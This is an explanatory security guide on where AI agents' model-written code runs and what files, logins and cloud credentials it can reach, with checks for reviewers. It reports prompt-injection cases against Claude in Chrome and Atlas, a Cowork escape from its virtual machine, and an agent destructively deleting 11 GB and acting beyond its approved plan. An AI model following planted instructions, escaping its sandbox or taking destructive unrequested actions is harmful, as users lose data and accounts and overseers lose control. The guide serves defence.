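1. Which process runs the model-written code? If it is the application's own process, the code has all the application's permissions. In a library with public source code, a search for exec and eval, a related Python function, is a good place to start.
2. If the code runs in a container, is the application in there too? A separate environment should contain only the code and the files it needs.
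3. Which account, folder and operating system does the short program above print? The application's own account and folder suggest that the code runs inside the application.
4. Do charts still appear when a developer blocks the connection to the hosted code service? If they do, something else is drawing them, either the application or the user's browser.
5. What event deletes the program's variables and files? "The session expires after 15 minutes" points to a hosted environment, while "we restart the application" points to code that runs inside it.

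## Finding the code in file tasks

An agent can save a plain text file without running any model-written code, because the harness can write the model's text straight to disk. Slide decks, spreadsheets, Word documents and PDFs are harder. A PowerPoint file, for example, is a compressed bundle of smaller files that describe the slides, layouts and fonts. A language model can't output that bundle as text, so it writes a program that builds the file.

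Suppose the manager of the household goods shop asks for a slide deck on the month's refunds. The agent might start with something like this:

```python
from pptx import Presentation

deck = Presentation()
slide = deck.slides.add_slide(deck.slide_layouts[1])
slide.shapes.title.text = "Refunds in May"
slide.placeholders[1].text = "Travel kettle: 212 units"
deck.save("refunds.pptx")
```

The first line loads a free library for making PowerPoint files. The rest creates an empty deck, adds a slide with a title and one line of text, and saves the result. The manager sees only a finished deck to download.

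Converting a PDF works much the same way. A program reads the text and tables from the PDF and writes them to a new file. Many PDFs record where each piece of text sits on the page but not which row or column it belongs to, so the program has to infer the table's structure from the positions. If it gets this wrong, a number can end up in the wrong column of a spreadsheet that otherwise looks finished.

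### A document feature that runs programs

Anthropic launched its version of this feature in September 2025 and presented it as document editing. Anthropic's *Claude can now create and edit files* (2025) begins with spreadsheets, documents, slide decks and PDFs, and mentions only later a "private computer environment" where Claude can write code and run programs. Anthropic first offered the feature as a preview to some paying customers and has since extended it to every plan, including the free one.

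Willison (2025), in *My review of Claude’s new Code Interpreter*, complained that the announcement avoided mentioning code execution. This is slightly unfair, since the announcement does mention it, but a customer who read only the list of document types would have missed it. The setting's name at launch, "Upgraded file creation and analysis", didn't help either. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* now calls it "Code execution and file creation", which makes it much clearer to an administrator what the switch does.

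Willison had Claude run commands to inspect its environment, a Linux container on Anthropic's servers with Python and Node.js (for running JavaScript). Commands ran as root, and Claude could install more Python packages. When Willison uploaded a database and asked for a PDF showing how its tables were connected, Claude produced the diagram in this environment, but the diagram's lines were hard to follow.

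Claude already had an "Analysis tool", which ran JavaScript in the user's browser. In Willison's settings, turning on the new feature turned off the old tool. An administrator's approval of the old tool therefore didn't cover the new one.

According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, by May 2026 the containers ran under gVisor, software that separates a container from the host machine's kernel. Each session had its own temporary file system, and the code could not access files on the user's computer. Separate network settings determine what the code can contact.

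### Scripts that come with a skill

The model doesn't write all the code in a file task. An Agent Skill is a folder of instructions for a particular kind of work, such as making presentations in a company's house style, and it may contain scripts. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's security testers, warns that these scripts can run as soon as the agent calls the skill.

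Users may not know they are using a skill. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about Claude Cowork* reports that Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, in January 2026 with built-in skills for presentations and other documents. Developers can also use skills in their own products. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Expands Claude Computer Use With Browser Access, Skills and File Storage* reports that Anthropic has made its programming interface for skills publicly available.

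A reviewer can read a skill's scripts in advance, unlike code the model writes itself, but the model still decides when to run a script and on which files. If the shop's designer supplies a script that puts the logo on every slide, a reviewer can tell from the script what it does to a deck, but not which decks Claude will run it on.

Skills can also come inside a Cowork plugin, which combines them with connections to outside services and with sub-agents, additional agents that take on part of a task. Someone who installs a plugin for its calendar connection may also install scripts. As of October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, organisations on the Enterprise plan could turn on a scan that checks skills and plugins for malicious content at installation. For anyone without the scan, it is worth opening the folder of a stranger's skill and looking for program files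 before using it.

### Copies and originals

The main advantage of working in a hosted environment is that if Claude ruins a spreadsheet the manager uploaded, the original on her computer is unaffected. The disadvantage is that she has to upload every file and download every result, which is tedious for a thousand photos.

Desktop agents avoid this by working directly in the user's folders. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* suggests asking Cowork to organise a Downloads folder by type and date, or to rename a batch of files so that their names follow a date pattern. For the shop's product photos, an agent might write this program:

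```python
from datetime import datetime
from pathlib import Path

for photo in sorted(Path("Photos").glob("*.jpg")):
    day = datetime.fromtimestamp(photo.stat().st_mtime)
    photo.rename(photo.with_name(f"{day:%Y-%m-%d}.jpg"))
```

The program renames each photo to the date its file last changed. It also destroys most of the photos, because on Linux and macOS this rename command replaces an existing file of the same name without a warning. Each photo therefore overwrites the previous one from the same day. If the thousand photos have 40 different dates, 40 photos remain, and the program finishes without an error. The manager could try again if these were uploaded copies, but if they were on her own disk, she would need a backup to get the other 960 back.

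A careful agent would add a number to each name, but the manager can't tell from her request whether hers will. Before the agent changes anything, she can ask for a list of old and new names and check that no new name appears twice.

### A request to "clean up" a folder

According to Age of Product's *Working with Cowork*, a user recording a first session on video on the day Cowork launched asked it to "clean up" a folder. Cowork ran `rm -rf` and deleted 11 GB of files. The command deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation or moving the files to the trash, so the user could not restore them from there.

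This account is second-hand, but Anthropic had warned of this kind of accident. ITPro reports that, at launch, the company said Claude might misinterpret instructions and could take "potentially destructive actions". It also urged users to keep backups. "Clean up" is easy to misinterpret because it can mean sorting files, archiving them or deleting them.

The command ran inside a virtual machine, which protected the rest of the computer but not that folder, because the user had given Cowork permission to change it.

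Anthropic later added a confirmation prompt, and as of October 2026 the company said that Claude always asked before permanently deleting files, even in the mode that skips all other approvals. The prompt would probably have prevented the January accident if the user had read it. It might not save the photos in the example above, because that program contains no delete command.

Anthropic also describes a setting that lets Cowork read and write files in a folder but not delete them. Before relying on this setting or on the prompt, a user should test how each handles overwriting, using a folder of copies. A backup that the agent can't reach protects against both deletion and overwriting.

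### Separating the agent from the computer

Anthropic has used two methods to limit what its agents can do on a user's machine. Claude Code, which it built for programmers, could originally read files freely but asked the user's permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention to each one as the number grew.

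The company then added a sandbox that uses security features of macOS and Linux. Programs inside it can read files and change those in the user's working folder, but they have no network access by default. The sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%. However, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether these limits apply, so a tired user or a malicious instruction can still cause a command to run without the limits.

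Anthropic didn't think this approach would suit office workers, who can't be expected to judge a typed command. Its example is a one-line command that finds and deletes every file ending in ".tmp" in a folder and its subfolders. Cowork therefore ran code in a full virtual machine on the user's computer. In May 2026, Anthropic said the machine could access only the folder the user had selected and one that holds Claude's settings. Passwords and keys stayed outside it.

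At first, the agent also ran inside the virtual machine. If the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether, so Anthropic moved the agent out and left only the code inside. The company says this had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still restricts the code.

Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes two ways the agent can change a file in local sessions. The agent can run code and shell commands inside a virtual machine, or it can use its own file tools, which run directly on the computer. A permission system in the application limits those tools to the connected folders. The file tools keep working if the virtual machine fails, so an administrator who blocks the virtual machine stops the code but not every change to the user's files.

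MCP servers installed on the computer also run outside the virtual machine, with the same permissions as any other program the user runs. A reviewer has to assess each one separately.

### The July 2026 report

In July 2026, researchers at the security company Accomplish AI reported that Cowork could escape its virtual machine on a Mac. After they connected one folder to a new session and sent a short message, the agent read and wrote files far outside that folder without any permission prompt. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, the agent could reach login keys and cloud service credentials. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been exposed.

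The escape relied on a flaw in Linux, which the virtual machine runs. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* says a fix had been available since mid-June. But the researchers also criticised Cowork's design, and advised Anthropic to share only the connected folders with the virtual machine instead of the whole disk. This advice is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in May that nothing else on the computer was visible to it. Anthropic may have been describing what was visible to ordinary code in the virtual machine, while the researchers gained more control than such code has.

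Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and didn't issue a direct fix, according to The Next Web. The next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default, which avoids this route to the user's files. Neither news report describes a criminal using the weakness the researchers demonstrated, but a company that still runs local sessions should ask Anthropic which parts of the disk its virtual machines can now reach.

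By October 2026, local sessions remained available only for existing desktop installations. Users on the Pro and Max plans could use them only for tasks they had started on their computers before 6 October. The table shows where code runs in each arrangement and which files on the user's computer the agent can change.

| Product | Where the code runs | Files on the user's computer that the agent can change |
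|---|---|---|
| Claude's file creation feature | Container on Anthropic's servers | None, because it works on uploaded copies |
| Cowork, cloud session | Temporary environment on Anthropic's servers | Files in connected folders, through the desktop app |
| Cowork, local session | Virtual machine on the user's computer | Files in connected folders |
| Claude Code with its sandbox on | The user's computer, with limits set by the operating system | Files in the working folder |

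The first two products run code on Anthropic's servers, but only the first always leaves the original files unchanged. In a cloud session, Cowork can reach the manager's connected folders whenever the desktop app is open and online, and any local file it opens this way is processed on Anthropic's servers. A reviewer therefore needs to ask both where the code runs and whether the agent can write to the original files.

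The answer to the second question depends on which folders users connect, and they may choose them without much thought. Syracuse University's security assessment, *Claude Cowork*, warns that people may not fully understand how much access they are granting, and that a folder could contain student records or credentials.

### Files that become code later

A sandbox controls a program while it runs, but the files the program writes can remain afterward. If the agent writes to a folder on the user's computer, other software may later read those files and treat some as commands.

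Start-up files are a common example. On many computers, the program for typing commands runs such a file every time it opens. Settings files for agents can also cause code to run, because some contain hooks, commands that are triggered automatically, for example when the user sends a message. According to NVIDIA's guide, hooks often run outside the sandbox.

An agent that can write to one of these files can therefore cause code to run later with the user's full permissions, even though its own code never left the sandbox. The risk depends heavily on which folder the user connects. A folder of product photos probably contains nothing that other software would run. The user's home folder usually contains several start-up files as well as all her documents, so connecting it for convenience gives the agent access to both.

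Claude Code had a related problem with settings from other people. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that could run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a programmer downloaded someone else's project to review it, and the project's settings contained a hook. Claude Code read the settings as it started, so the hook ran before the programmer saw the prompt asking whether to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before reading or running a project's settings.

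That fix deals with folders the user hasn't trusted yet, but an agent can also change the settings in a folder the user already trusts. NVIDIA's solution is to block agents from writing to settings files, even with the user's approval, so that only the user can edit them, by hand.

A file that contains no code can also influence the code Claude writes later. Cowork lets users attach standing instructions to a folder, and Claude can update these instructions during a session. If a malicious instruction gets into them, Claude reads it again in later sessions and may follow it when writing code. Anthropic lists this kind of lasting contamination among the problems it expects to grow.

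After a file task, it is worth checking every file the agent created or changed, not only the ones the user asked for. On a Mac, this includes files whose names begin with a dot. Many programs use these files for their settings, and the normal folder view hides them.

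## Finding the code in web search and browser automation

Newer versions of Anthropic's web search tool use code to filter their results, which Anthropic calls dynamic filtering, even though web search looks like a safe tool that only sends a query and returns text. A developer can recognise these versions by the date in their names. The basic version is web_search_20250305, and web_search_20260209 introduced dynamic filtering.

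Browser agents can also run code. Depending on the agent's design, that code can access only a single web page or every file on the user's computer. If the agent is filling in a form, the user sees the same completed form in both cases.

### Filtering search results with code

Take the manager's question about a recall of the travel kettle. With the basic tool, Anthropic loads every search result into Claude's context, although much of the text may have nothing to do with the question. With filtering, Claude first writes a program along these lines:

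```python
for page in search("travel kettle recall"):
    for paragraph in page.text.split("\n"):
        if "recall" in paragraph.lower():
            print(page.url, paragraph)
```

The program runs the search, keeps the paragraphs that contain the word "recall" and prints them with their web addresses. Claude then answers from a few paragraphs instead of several full pages. Like the filter for "pending" orders, the program can miss relevant paragraphs that use different wording, such as a notice to "stop using" the kettle that doesn't contain the word "recall".

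Anthropic published results for two models on two tests when it released the feature in February 2026. Each BrowseComp question requires one piece of information that is deliberately hard to find. DeepsearchQA questions have many correct answers, and a model gets a high F1 score only if it finds most of them and includes few wrong ones.

| Test | Model | Without filtering | With filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
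| BrowseComp, accuracy | Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 46.6% |
| BrowseComp, accuracy | Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 61.6% |
| DeepsearchQA, F1 | Sonnet 4.6 | 52.6% | 59.4% |
| DeepsearchQA, F1 | Opus 4.6 | 69.8% | 77.3% |

Anthropic describes this as an average improvement of 11%, with 24% fewer input tokens. The 11% matches the average gain in percentage points. Relative to the scores without filtering, the average gain is about 25%.

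Although filtering reduced input tokens, Anthropic found that it lowered the price-weighted cost for Sonnet 4.6 but raised it for Opus 4.6. Claude has to write the filter, and providers usually charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads. Both tests consist of difficult searches, so a shop whose agent mostly looks up delivery times shouldn't expect gains of this size. Anthropic recommends that developers measure the cost on their own typical searches.

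### What the filter can reach

The filter runs in the same kind of container as Anthropic's ordinary code tool. The container has no internet connection, and Anthropic limits the filter to files in the container's workspace. The filter can still search the web by calling the search tool, which Anthropic runs outside the container. It can reach the web only through the search and page-fetching tools that the developer has allowed.

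A reviewer should check what else is in the workspace. If the application handles the recall question in a container that already holds the manager's refund file, the filter may be able to read customers' names while it processes pages written by strangers.

Anthropic adds this container automatically, which can cause confusion in an application that already has a code tool. Suppose the shop's developer has given the agent a tool for running commands on the shop's own server. When he upgrades the search tool, Claude has two places to run code, and they share no files. Anthropic warns that Claude can use the wrong one, or act as if files in one were available in the other. It advises explaining the difference in the model's instructions. This may reduce mistakes, but Claude could still run a command on the shop's server that was intended for Anthropic's container.

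An agent may have web search even if its developer didn't choose to add it, because Anthropic's hosted agent service turns it on by default, with no limit on the number of searches. Developers who call the model directly can set a limit for each turn, which is the work Claude does on one message. But a long turn can span several requests, and searches that code ran in earlier requests don't count towards the limit, so an agent with filtering on can exceed it.

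### Zero data retention and health data

Filtering also changes what Anthropic stores. Some companies have a zero data retention arrangement. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, this means Anthropic doesn't store their prompts or the model's responses after returning them. The basic search tool qualifies for this arrangement, but the newer versions don't by default because they use code containers, whose data Anthropic keeps for up to 30 days.

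Dynamic filtering is also ineligible for use under HIPAA, the US law that protects health information. If a clinic's developer upgrades the search tool to get better answers, that change alone could move patients' questions outside the protections the clinic had arranged.

Anthropic's *Server tools* explains how to turn the filtering off. The developer adds one line to the tool's definition:

```json
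{
  "type": "web_search_20260318",
  "name": "web_search",
  "allowed_callers": ["direct"]
}
```

The last setting determines what may call the search tool. "Direct" means only the model can call it, so no program runs in between. The page-fetching tool has the same default and needs its own line. If a model can't call tools from code, the API returns an error until the developer adds the setting.

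This makes the newer search versions eligible for zero data retention again. It should also make them eligible under HIPAA, since Anthropic lists search itself as eligible and excludes only the filtering. But Anthropic gives the instruction only for zero data retention, so a clinic should ask for confirmation.

Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and their 5.1 versions, so turning off filtering doesn't bring those models under a zero data retention arrangement unless Anthropic has expressly authorised it.

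### Clicks and typing

Unlike a search tool, a browser agent can log in to the kettle maker's supplier website and file a warranty claim, because it operates the site much as a person would. For example, the MCP server for Playwright, Microsoft's open-source software for controlling browsers, offers three ways to operate a site, which differ greatly in how much they let the agent do.

In the simplest form of browser automation, the model clicks and types through fixed tools and writes no code. Playwright sends the model a text description of the page, based on the accessibility tree that browsers prepare for screen readers. Each control has a short label. If the order number box is labelled e5, the model uses Playwright to type "1182" into e5 and then click the button labelled e9.

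Those actions can still do a lot because the website treats them as the user's own. If the manager is logged in to the supplier website, a click can submit a claim, withdraw one or change the bank account for repayments. One of Playwright's standard tools can also upload files to a website.

The agent may also use a login from before the task began. By default, Playwright saves cookies and logins between sessions, with a separate browser profile for each project. If the manager logged in last week, the agent may still be logged in today. A developer can choose an isolated mode, where each session starts fresh. Another mode connects the agent to tabs already open in the user's browser, so it can use any account that is logged in there.

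Websites can add their own tools through an experimental feature called WebMCP, which lets the page in the current tab offer functions that Playwright passes on to the agent. The website writes the names and descriptions of these tools, and Playwright warns developers not to trust them. A reviewer who reads only Playwright's own list may therefore miss some of the agent's tools.

### Scripts inside the page

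Playwright's browser_evaluate tool runs JavaScript that the model has written inside the open web page. Suppose the supplier website lists 300 claims and the manager asks how many the supplier rejected. The model could read the whole list, or it could run this:

```javascript
() => [...document.querySelectorAll("tr.claim")]
  .filter(row => row.innerText.includes("Rejected"))
  .length
```

The script counts the table rows that are marked as claims and contain "Rejected". The manager gets her answer but sees nothing change in the browser window. Playwright opens a visible window by default, so she can follow clicks and typing, but the window doesn't show a script like this.

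A page script can read everything in the page, including fields that the site hides from view. It can also send requests to the site, and the browser attaches the user's login to them. Sites can prevent scripts from reading the login cookie, but a script can still act as the user without reading it. On the supplier website, it could open or change every claim without any visible clicks.

Browsers limit the damage through the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one site from reading another site's data. A page script also can't open files on the computer. However, Playwright lets the model save a script's result to a file instead of returning it as text, so page data may remain on disk after the task.

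Playwright suggests using its ordinary tools to read text and fill in forms, and page scripts for details such as a page's computed styles (the fonts, colours and sizes the browser calculates). This is only guidance, so a model with both kinds of tool can still use a script where a few clicks would do.

### Code in the automation server

The third tool, browser_run_code_unsafe, runs the model's JavaScript in the Playwright server, the program that controls the browser. Playwright's documentation calls this "RCE-equivalent". RCE, or remote code execution, is a serious kind of security flaw that lets someone run programs of their choice on another person's computer.

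In the standard setup, the server is a program on the user's own computer, not a machine in a data centre. As with Vanna's charts, the model's code has the permissions of the program it runs in, so it can use the user's files and network connection. It can also read environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, which often include passwords and keys.

An agent may use this tool for ordinary reasons, such as reaching a form in a separate frame inside the page or waiting for a loading message to disappear. Playwright also recommends it for complicated tasks with many steps. One of Playwright's examples gives a web page permission to use the clipboard and then reads its contents. If the manager has just copied a password, the code would read it.

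| Method | Where model-written code runs | What the agent can touch |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and typing | Nowhere | Anything the site lets the logged-in user do, and files the agent uploads |
| browser_evaluate | Inside the open page | The page's content, including hidden parts, and the site through the user's login |
| browser_run_code_unsafe | In the Playwright server | The browser and its logins, and the server's files, network and environment |

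Playwright tells developers to enable the third tool only for MCP clients they trust, but it lists both code tools among the core tools that are "always enabled", alongside clicking and typing. A developer who installs the server so that an agent can fill in forms therefore also gives the agent the ability to run code on the computer. The developer can set the harness to refuse calls to browser_run_code_unsafe, but only if they know the tool exists.

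The client's own sandbox may not cover MCP servers. For example, Playwright works with Claude Desktop, but MCP servers on the user's computer run outside the virtual machine that Cowork uses for its code.

Other developers are likely to move from clicks to code. OpenAI's *Computer use* guide from the time of GPT-5.4 presented clicks, custom tools and code as three workable designs. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI recommends code and keeps its click tool as an alternative. The model writes a script, which can contain loops and conditions, and the developer's application runs it and returns the output with any screenshots. The environment stays open so the next script can continue the work.

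OpenAI tells developers to run these scripts in an isolated browser or desktop environment, but developers have to set up that isolation themselves. Two products that use the same model to fill in the same form could therefore give the script access to very different things. One might run it in a fresh virtual machine and the other on an employee's laptop.

### Claude in Chrome

Claude in Chrome is an extension that lets Claude work in the user's Chrome browser. Anthropic opened a beta to all paying customers in December 2025. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* described Claude's actions as reading and typing text, clicking links, moving between pages and filling out forms. A customer could easily conclude from this description that Claude only clicks and types.

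Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes tools that the security company found by extracting the tool list from Claude's instructions. One runs JavaScript in the open page, much like Playwright's browser_evaluate. Another lists the page's network requests. It leaves out their headers and contents, but Zenity says the list can still reveal login tokens and session identifiers. A third reads messages that websites write to the browser's console, a log meant for developers. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, passed on Zenity's warning on 7 January 2026 in *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks* (2026).

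Zenity was particularly concerned that Claude was always logged in as the user, with no setting to change this. The same-origin policy also protects users less than usual here. It confines each script to one site, but Claude can read an email in one tab, open the user's cloud drive in another and run a new script there.

In Zenity Labs' second *Claude in Chrome* study, a user asked Claude to summarise her recent emails, one of which contained hidden instructions. Claude gave her the summary, but it also followed the instructions and ran a script in the page. The script loaded the harmful code from an outside source, so Claude never saw that code, and a log of what Claude wrote wouldn't have contained it.

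In the demonstrations, the researchers copied the contents of the inbox and gave themselves access to every file in the user's Google Drive. Changing the password would not have removed that access. They also took over accounts at Slack, X and Claude itself, using the confirmation messages those services sent to the inbox. Someone who controls an email account can often reset the passwords of many other accounts, so a script that can read one website may give an attacker access to several.

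The attack worked even when the user had told Claude to ask before acting. In that mode, Claude proposed a plan with a list of websites, and the user approved it. Claude didn't need separate approval to run a page script. In its first study, Zenity had also seen Claude visit Wikipedia, which the approved plan didn't mention.

Zenity first reported the problem on 27 December 2025 through HackerOne, a service that handles reports of security flaws. Anthropic closed the report a month later as "informative", a label for reports that don't lead to a fix. HackerOne closed a second report, on the account takeovers, as a duplicate. Anthropic then told Zenity that this report wasn't eligible for its vulnerability disclosure programme. Zenity says the weaknesses "persist to this day", and SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* also describes them as unpatched.

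Anthropic has changed the product considerably since those reports. One automated check now looks for malicious instructions in what Claude reads, and another compares each action with the user's request before the action runs. In Anthropic's own tests, very few attacks still succeeded against its newest models. These checks might well stop the attack Zenity described, but neither company has published a test of this. Zenity doesn't say which version it last tested, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention page scripts or Zenity's reports.

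The protection also depends on a setting. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists three modes:

- "Manually approve" replaces the old mode that asked before acting. The guide first says that Claude pauses before each action, but then explains that Claude works independently once the user has approved its plan, apart from sensitive steps such as downloading a file.
- "Automatically approve" lets Claude continue without asking while the automated check reviews each action.
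- "Skip all approvals" turns off both the questions and the automatic check of actions.

The guide doesn't specify how "Manually approve" treats a page script on a website that is already in the plan. An administrator who relies on that mode should ask Anthropic.

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, as of late 2026 the side panel runs as a Cowork session on several plans, and Cowork's risks and safeguards also apply. A reviewer therefore needs to consider Cowork's code environment and connected folders as well as the web page.

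Anthropic suggests using a separate browser profile that isn't logged in to sensitive accounts. This is probably the most useful precaution for an individual user, because it limits what both clicks and scripts can reach. If the manager's profile for Claude is logged in only to her supplier account, a malicious page can't use her email account to reset other passwords. Organisations can also restrict Claude to a list of approved websites.

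### OpenAI's browsers

OpenAI initially took a stricter approach to code. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* said that the agent in the Atlas browser "cannot run code in the browser", download files or install extensions.

Even so, Atlas remained vulnerable to hidden instructions. SecurityWeek reports that Zenity redirected the agent with a comment on a public X post. In one demonstration, the agent sent fraudulent messages to all the user's WhatsApp contacts. In another, it filled an Amazon basket and changed the delivery address. Atlas couldn't press the final purchase button, so it had Amazon's shopping assistant place the order. OpenAI acknowledged the findings, but SecurityWeek says there is no easy fix, because such a browser is designed to read pages and act on them across logged-in sites.

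Atlas could do serious harm using the user's login, even without running scripts in the page. Scripts made the attack on Claude in Chrome faster and harder to notice, since they could process a whole inbox or drive while the user saw an ordinary summary. Removing the script tool is therefore worthwhile, but an agent that can only click still needs limits on which accounts it can use.

OpenAI has continued to offer browser tools but has not kept its restriction on code. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026 and that its functions would move into ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to OpenAI's *In-app browser*, Codex can run JavaScript in its built-in browser to inspect a page but not to change it.

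TestingCatalog's *OpenAI released CDP support for browser use on Codex* reports that a developer mode gives Codex access to the Chrome DevTools Protocol, the interface behind Chrome's developer tools. Codex can then inspect network traffic and rewrite the page, both in the built-in browser and in Chrome. Nishimura (2026), in *I observed ChatGPT Web's DOM, communications, and API responses*, tried the mode in June and found that the user has to turn on full access first.

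The browser determines which logins the agent can use. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes three options. The built-in browser keeps its cookies separate from Chrome's. A cloud browser runs remotely and can continue a task in the background. The Chrome extension uses the person's existing profile, including open tabs and logged-in accounts. OpenAI's pages are inconsistent about whether people can log in to websites in the built-in browser, so a company shouldn't assume that it has no logged-in accounts.

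OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* lists the broad permissions the extension needs: access to the page debugger and permission to read and change data on all websites. By default, Codex asks before it uses each new site, and the user can allow the site for one chat or permanently. The user's answers determine what OpenAI's software lets the agent do within the limits of Chrome's permissions. If a user turns on the setting that always allows browser content, Codex stops asking about websites, but the extension keeps the same permissions in Chrome.

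### A test page

Product descriptions may not settle whether a browser agent can run scripts, and the answer can change with an update. A reviewer can check with a private web page that contains a line like this:

```html
<h1 data-check="heron-42">Returns policy</h1>
```

The browser displays only "Returns policy", and "heron-42" isn't in the accessibility tree either. The reviewer opens the page and asks the agent for the value of "data-check" in the heading. An agent that works only from screenshots and the accessibility tree can't answer. A correct answer means that the agent read the page's code with a script, developer tools or a separate tool that downloads the page. A wrong answer is less conclusive, because the agent may have a script tool that it didn't use.

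## Working out what the running code can reach

The program that answers the manager's question about refunds has the same access as any other program running under the same account. Its reach is everything it can read, change or contact, directly or with credentials it finds.

A reviewer can list what the code can reach in two ways, and each misses something. The reviewer can run a harmless program inside the environment to see what is there now, including files that someone forgot to delete. The reviewer can also check the settings and permissions outside the environment to see what its credentials allow, even if no program has used them yet. For each item, the reviewer should record whether the code can read it, change it or only connect to it, and whether it contains another credential.

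### Files, folders and environment variables

A program can open any file its account has permission to read. Some of these files may be on another machine. A mounted folder looks like an ordinary folder, but its contents are stored elsewhere, such as on the user's own disk or a company's shared drive. The code opens these files with the same command it uses for local files, so the list should give each folder's real location.

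Developers often store passwords in environment variables to keep them out of the source code. A program normally passes its environment variables on to every program it starts. Model-written code may therefore inherit a password that the developer meant only for the harness, and it can read that password with one line of code.

This short program makes a first list:

```python
import os
from pathlib import Path

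print(sorted(os.environ))
for folder in [Path.home(), Path.cwd(), *Path("/").iterdir()]:
    print(folder, os.access(folder, os.R_OK), os.access(folder, os.W_OK))
```

The program prints the names of the environment variables but not their values, because anything it prints goes to the model and perhaps into a log. A name such as ORDERS_DB_PASSWORD is enough for the reviewer to ask the developer what the password opens. The program then prints whether the code can read and write in the home folder, the working folder and every top-level folder. On Linux, the `mount` command shows which folders come from elsewhere.

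Marking a file as private doesn't always stop an agent's code from reading it. AgentCore Runtime, Amazon's service for hosting whole agents, can give an agent a persistent file system. According to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, that file system records each file's permissions but doesn't enforce them, because the agent is the only user of its virtual machine.

### The cloud role and the address that issues its keys

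In a cloud service, the most important item on the list is often the role, the named set of permissions that the provider attaches to a running program. To use the role, the program needs temporary keys, which it gets from a metadata service at a local address inside the machine.

The provider's standard software usually makes this request automatically, so a line of Python that opens a stored file can work without specifying a key. According to GDP Labs' *Sandbox*, a guide to software that connects to AgentCore, that software first tries AWS keys supplied in the code, then looks in environment variables, and then in other standard places such as roles and a credentials file in the home folder, so a reviewer should check all of them.

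AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that any code running in the virtual machine can get the role's keys from the local address. This is true in every network mode, so cutting off the internet doesn't stop code from getting the keys.

AWS has since tightened the metadata service, but this makes little difference to model-written code. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the service answered simple requests without requiring a session token. According to Unit 42, newly deployed agents have required the token since February 2026, while Code Interpreter has accepted requests with or without it. The token helps against outsiders who trick a web application into fetching the keys for them, but code inside the machine can request the token itself, so a reviewer should count the keys as reachable either way.

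The list should also include everything the role allows, even permissions that the network appears to block, and note separately what the network blocks. Code Interpreter's Sandbox mode lets code use S3 storage but blocks many other services. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* explains that the code reaches S3 through the role, and that someone who copied the role's keys could use its other permissions from outside the sandbox. The attacker would first need a way to get the keys out, and could use them only until they expired.

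AWS says an agent's role should have no more privileges than the people who can use the agent. If the warehouse manager can't open the payroll files, her agent's role shouldn't be able to open them either, because she may then be able to read them by asking the agent.

A developer can create a Code Interpreter without a role, according to BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation*, which leaves no role to check and no role keys for the metadata service to return. This is a good choice when the code only needs an uploaded file.

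The blog haitmg.pl reports that when a script asks AWS for a list of the interpreters in a company's account, Amazon's ready-made interpreter doesn't appear, so the reviewer should also search the application's source code for that interpreter's ID. The account's log can help find interpreters that the company created itself, because AWS records their creation by default, according to Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role*, a guide for security teams watching for new resources with roles.

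### Databases and connected applications

Code needs an address and usually a login to connect to a database. It may find both in an environment variable or a settings file. If it runs inside the application, as Vanna's chart code did, it may also be able to use a connection the application has already opened. The database would normally accept the code's queries because the login is valid.

With connected business applications, the code may never receive the login, because the harness adds it to each request. The reviewer should therefore list the account behind the tool and everything the tool lets the code do with it. "The manager's Google Drive account, including files that colleagues have shared with her" is a much more useful entry than "Google Drive", because it shows that the code may reach other people's documents.

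A reviewer should also check what the login can change. Developers sometimes give a reporting tool the same database login as the main application, which has to add and edit orders. The tool may have only read data so far, but a program that uses its login can also delete orders.

### Login sessions and internal services

Code running in a web page, such as a Playwright page script, can act with the user's login for that site. Command-line programs also often save a login in the user's home folder. If the manager's agent runs code under her account on her laptop, the code can start one of these programs and act as her without knowing any password.

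The easiest way to list browser sessions is to open the agent's profile and see which sites it is logged in to. With single sign-on, one login opens many applications, so a profile that appears to be logged in to one site may give access to payroll, email and the staff directory. Companies that use single sign-on should list every application the login opens.

Internal network services need a separate check because some don't require a login. For example, a company may let any computer in its building open the stock system because it assumes outsiders can't connect to its network. Code running on that network could then open the stock system too. The person who manages the network can say which internal addresses the code environment can contact and which of them require a login.

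Some services run inside the environment, so a reviewer who considers only outside connections would miss them. Each AgentCore Runtime virtual machine, for example, contains a small server that manages the session and can run commands. AWS says misuse of this server can't affect other sessions, and advises developers to stop agents from making unnecessary requests to local addresses.

### Data from earlier tasks

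Code can read whatever an earlier task left in a folder, in memory or in a saved conversation. It doesn't have to bypass anything, because the old files are part of the environment it runs in.

When an AgentCore Runtime session ends, AWS shuts down its virtual machine and clears the memory. But the developer's application is responsible for limiting each session to one user. Files in a persistent file system also need checking, because they are meant to outlast the session.

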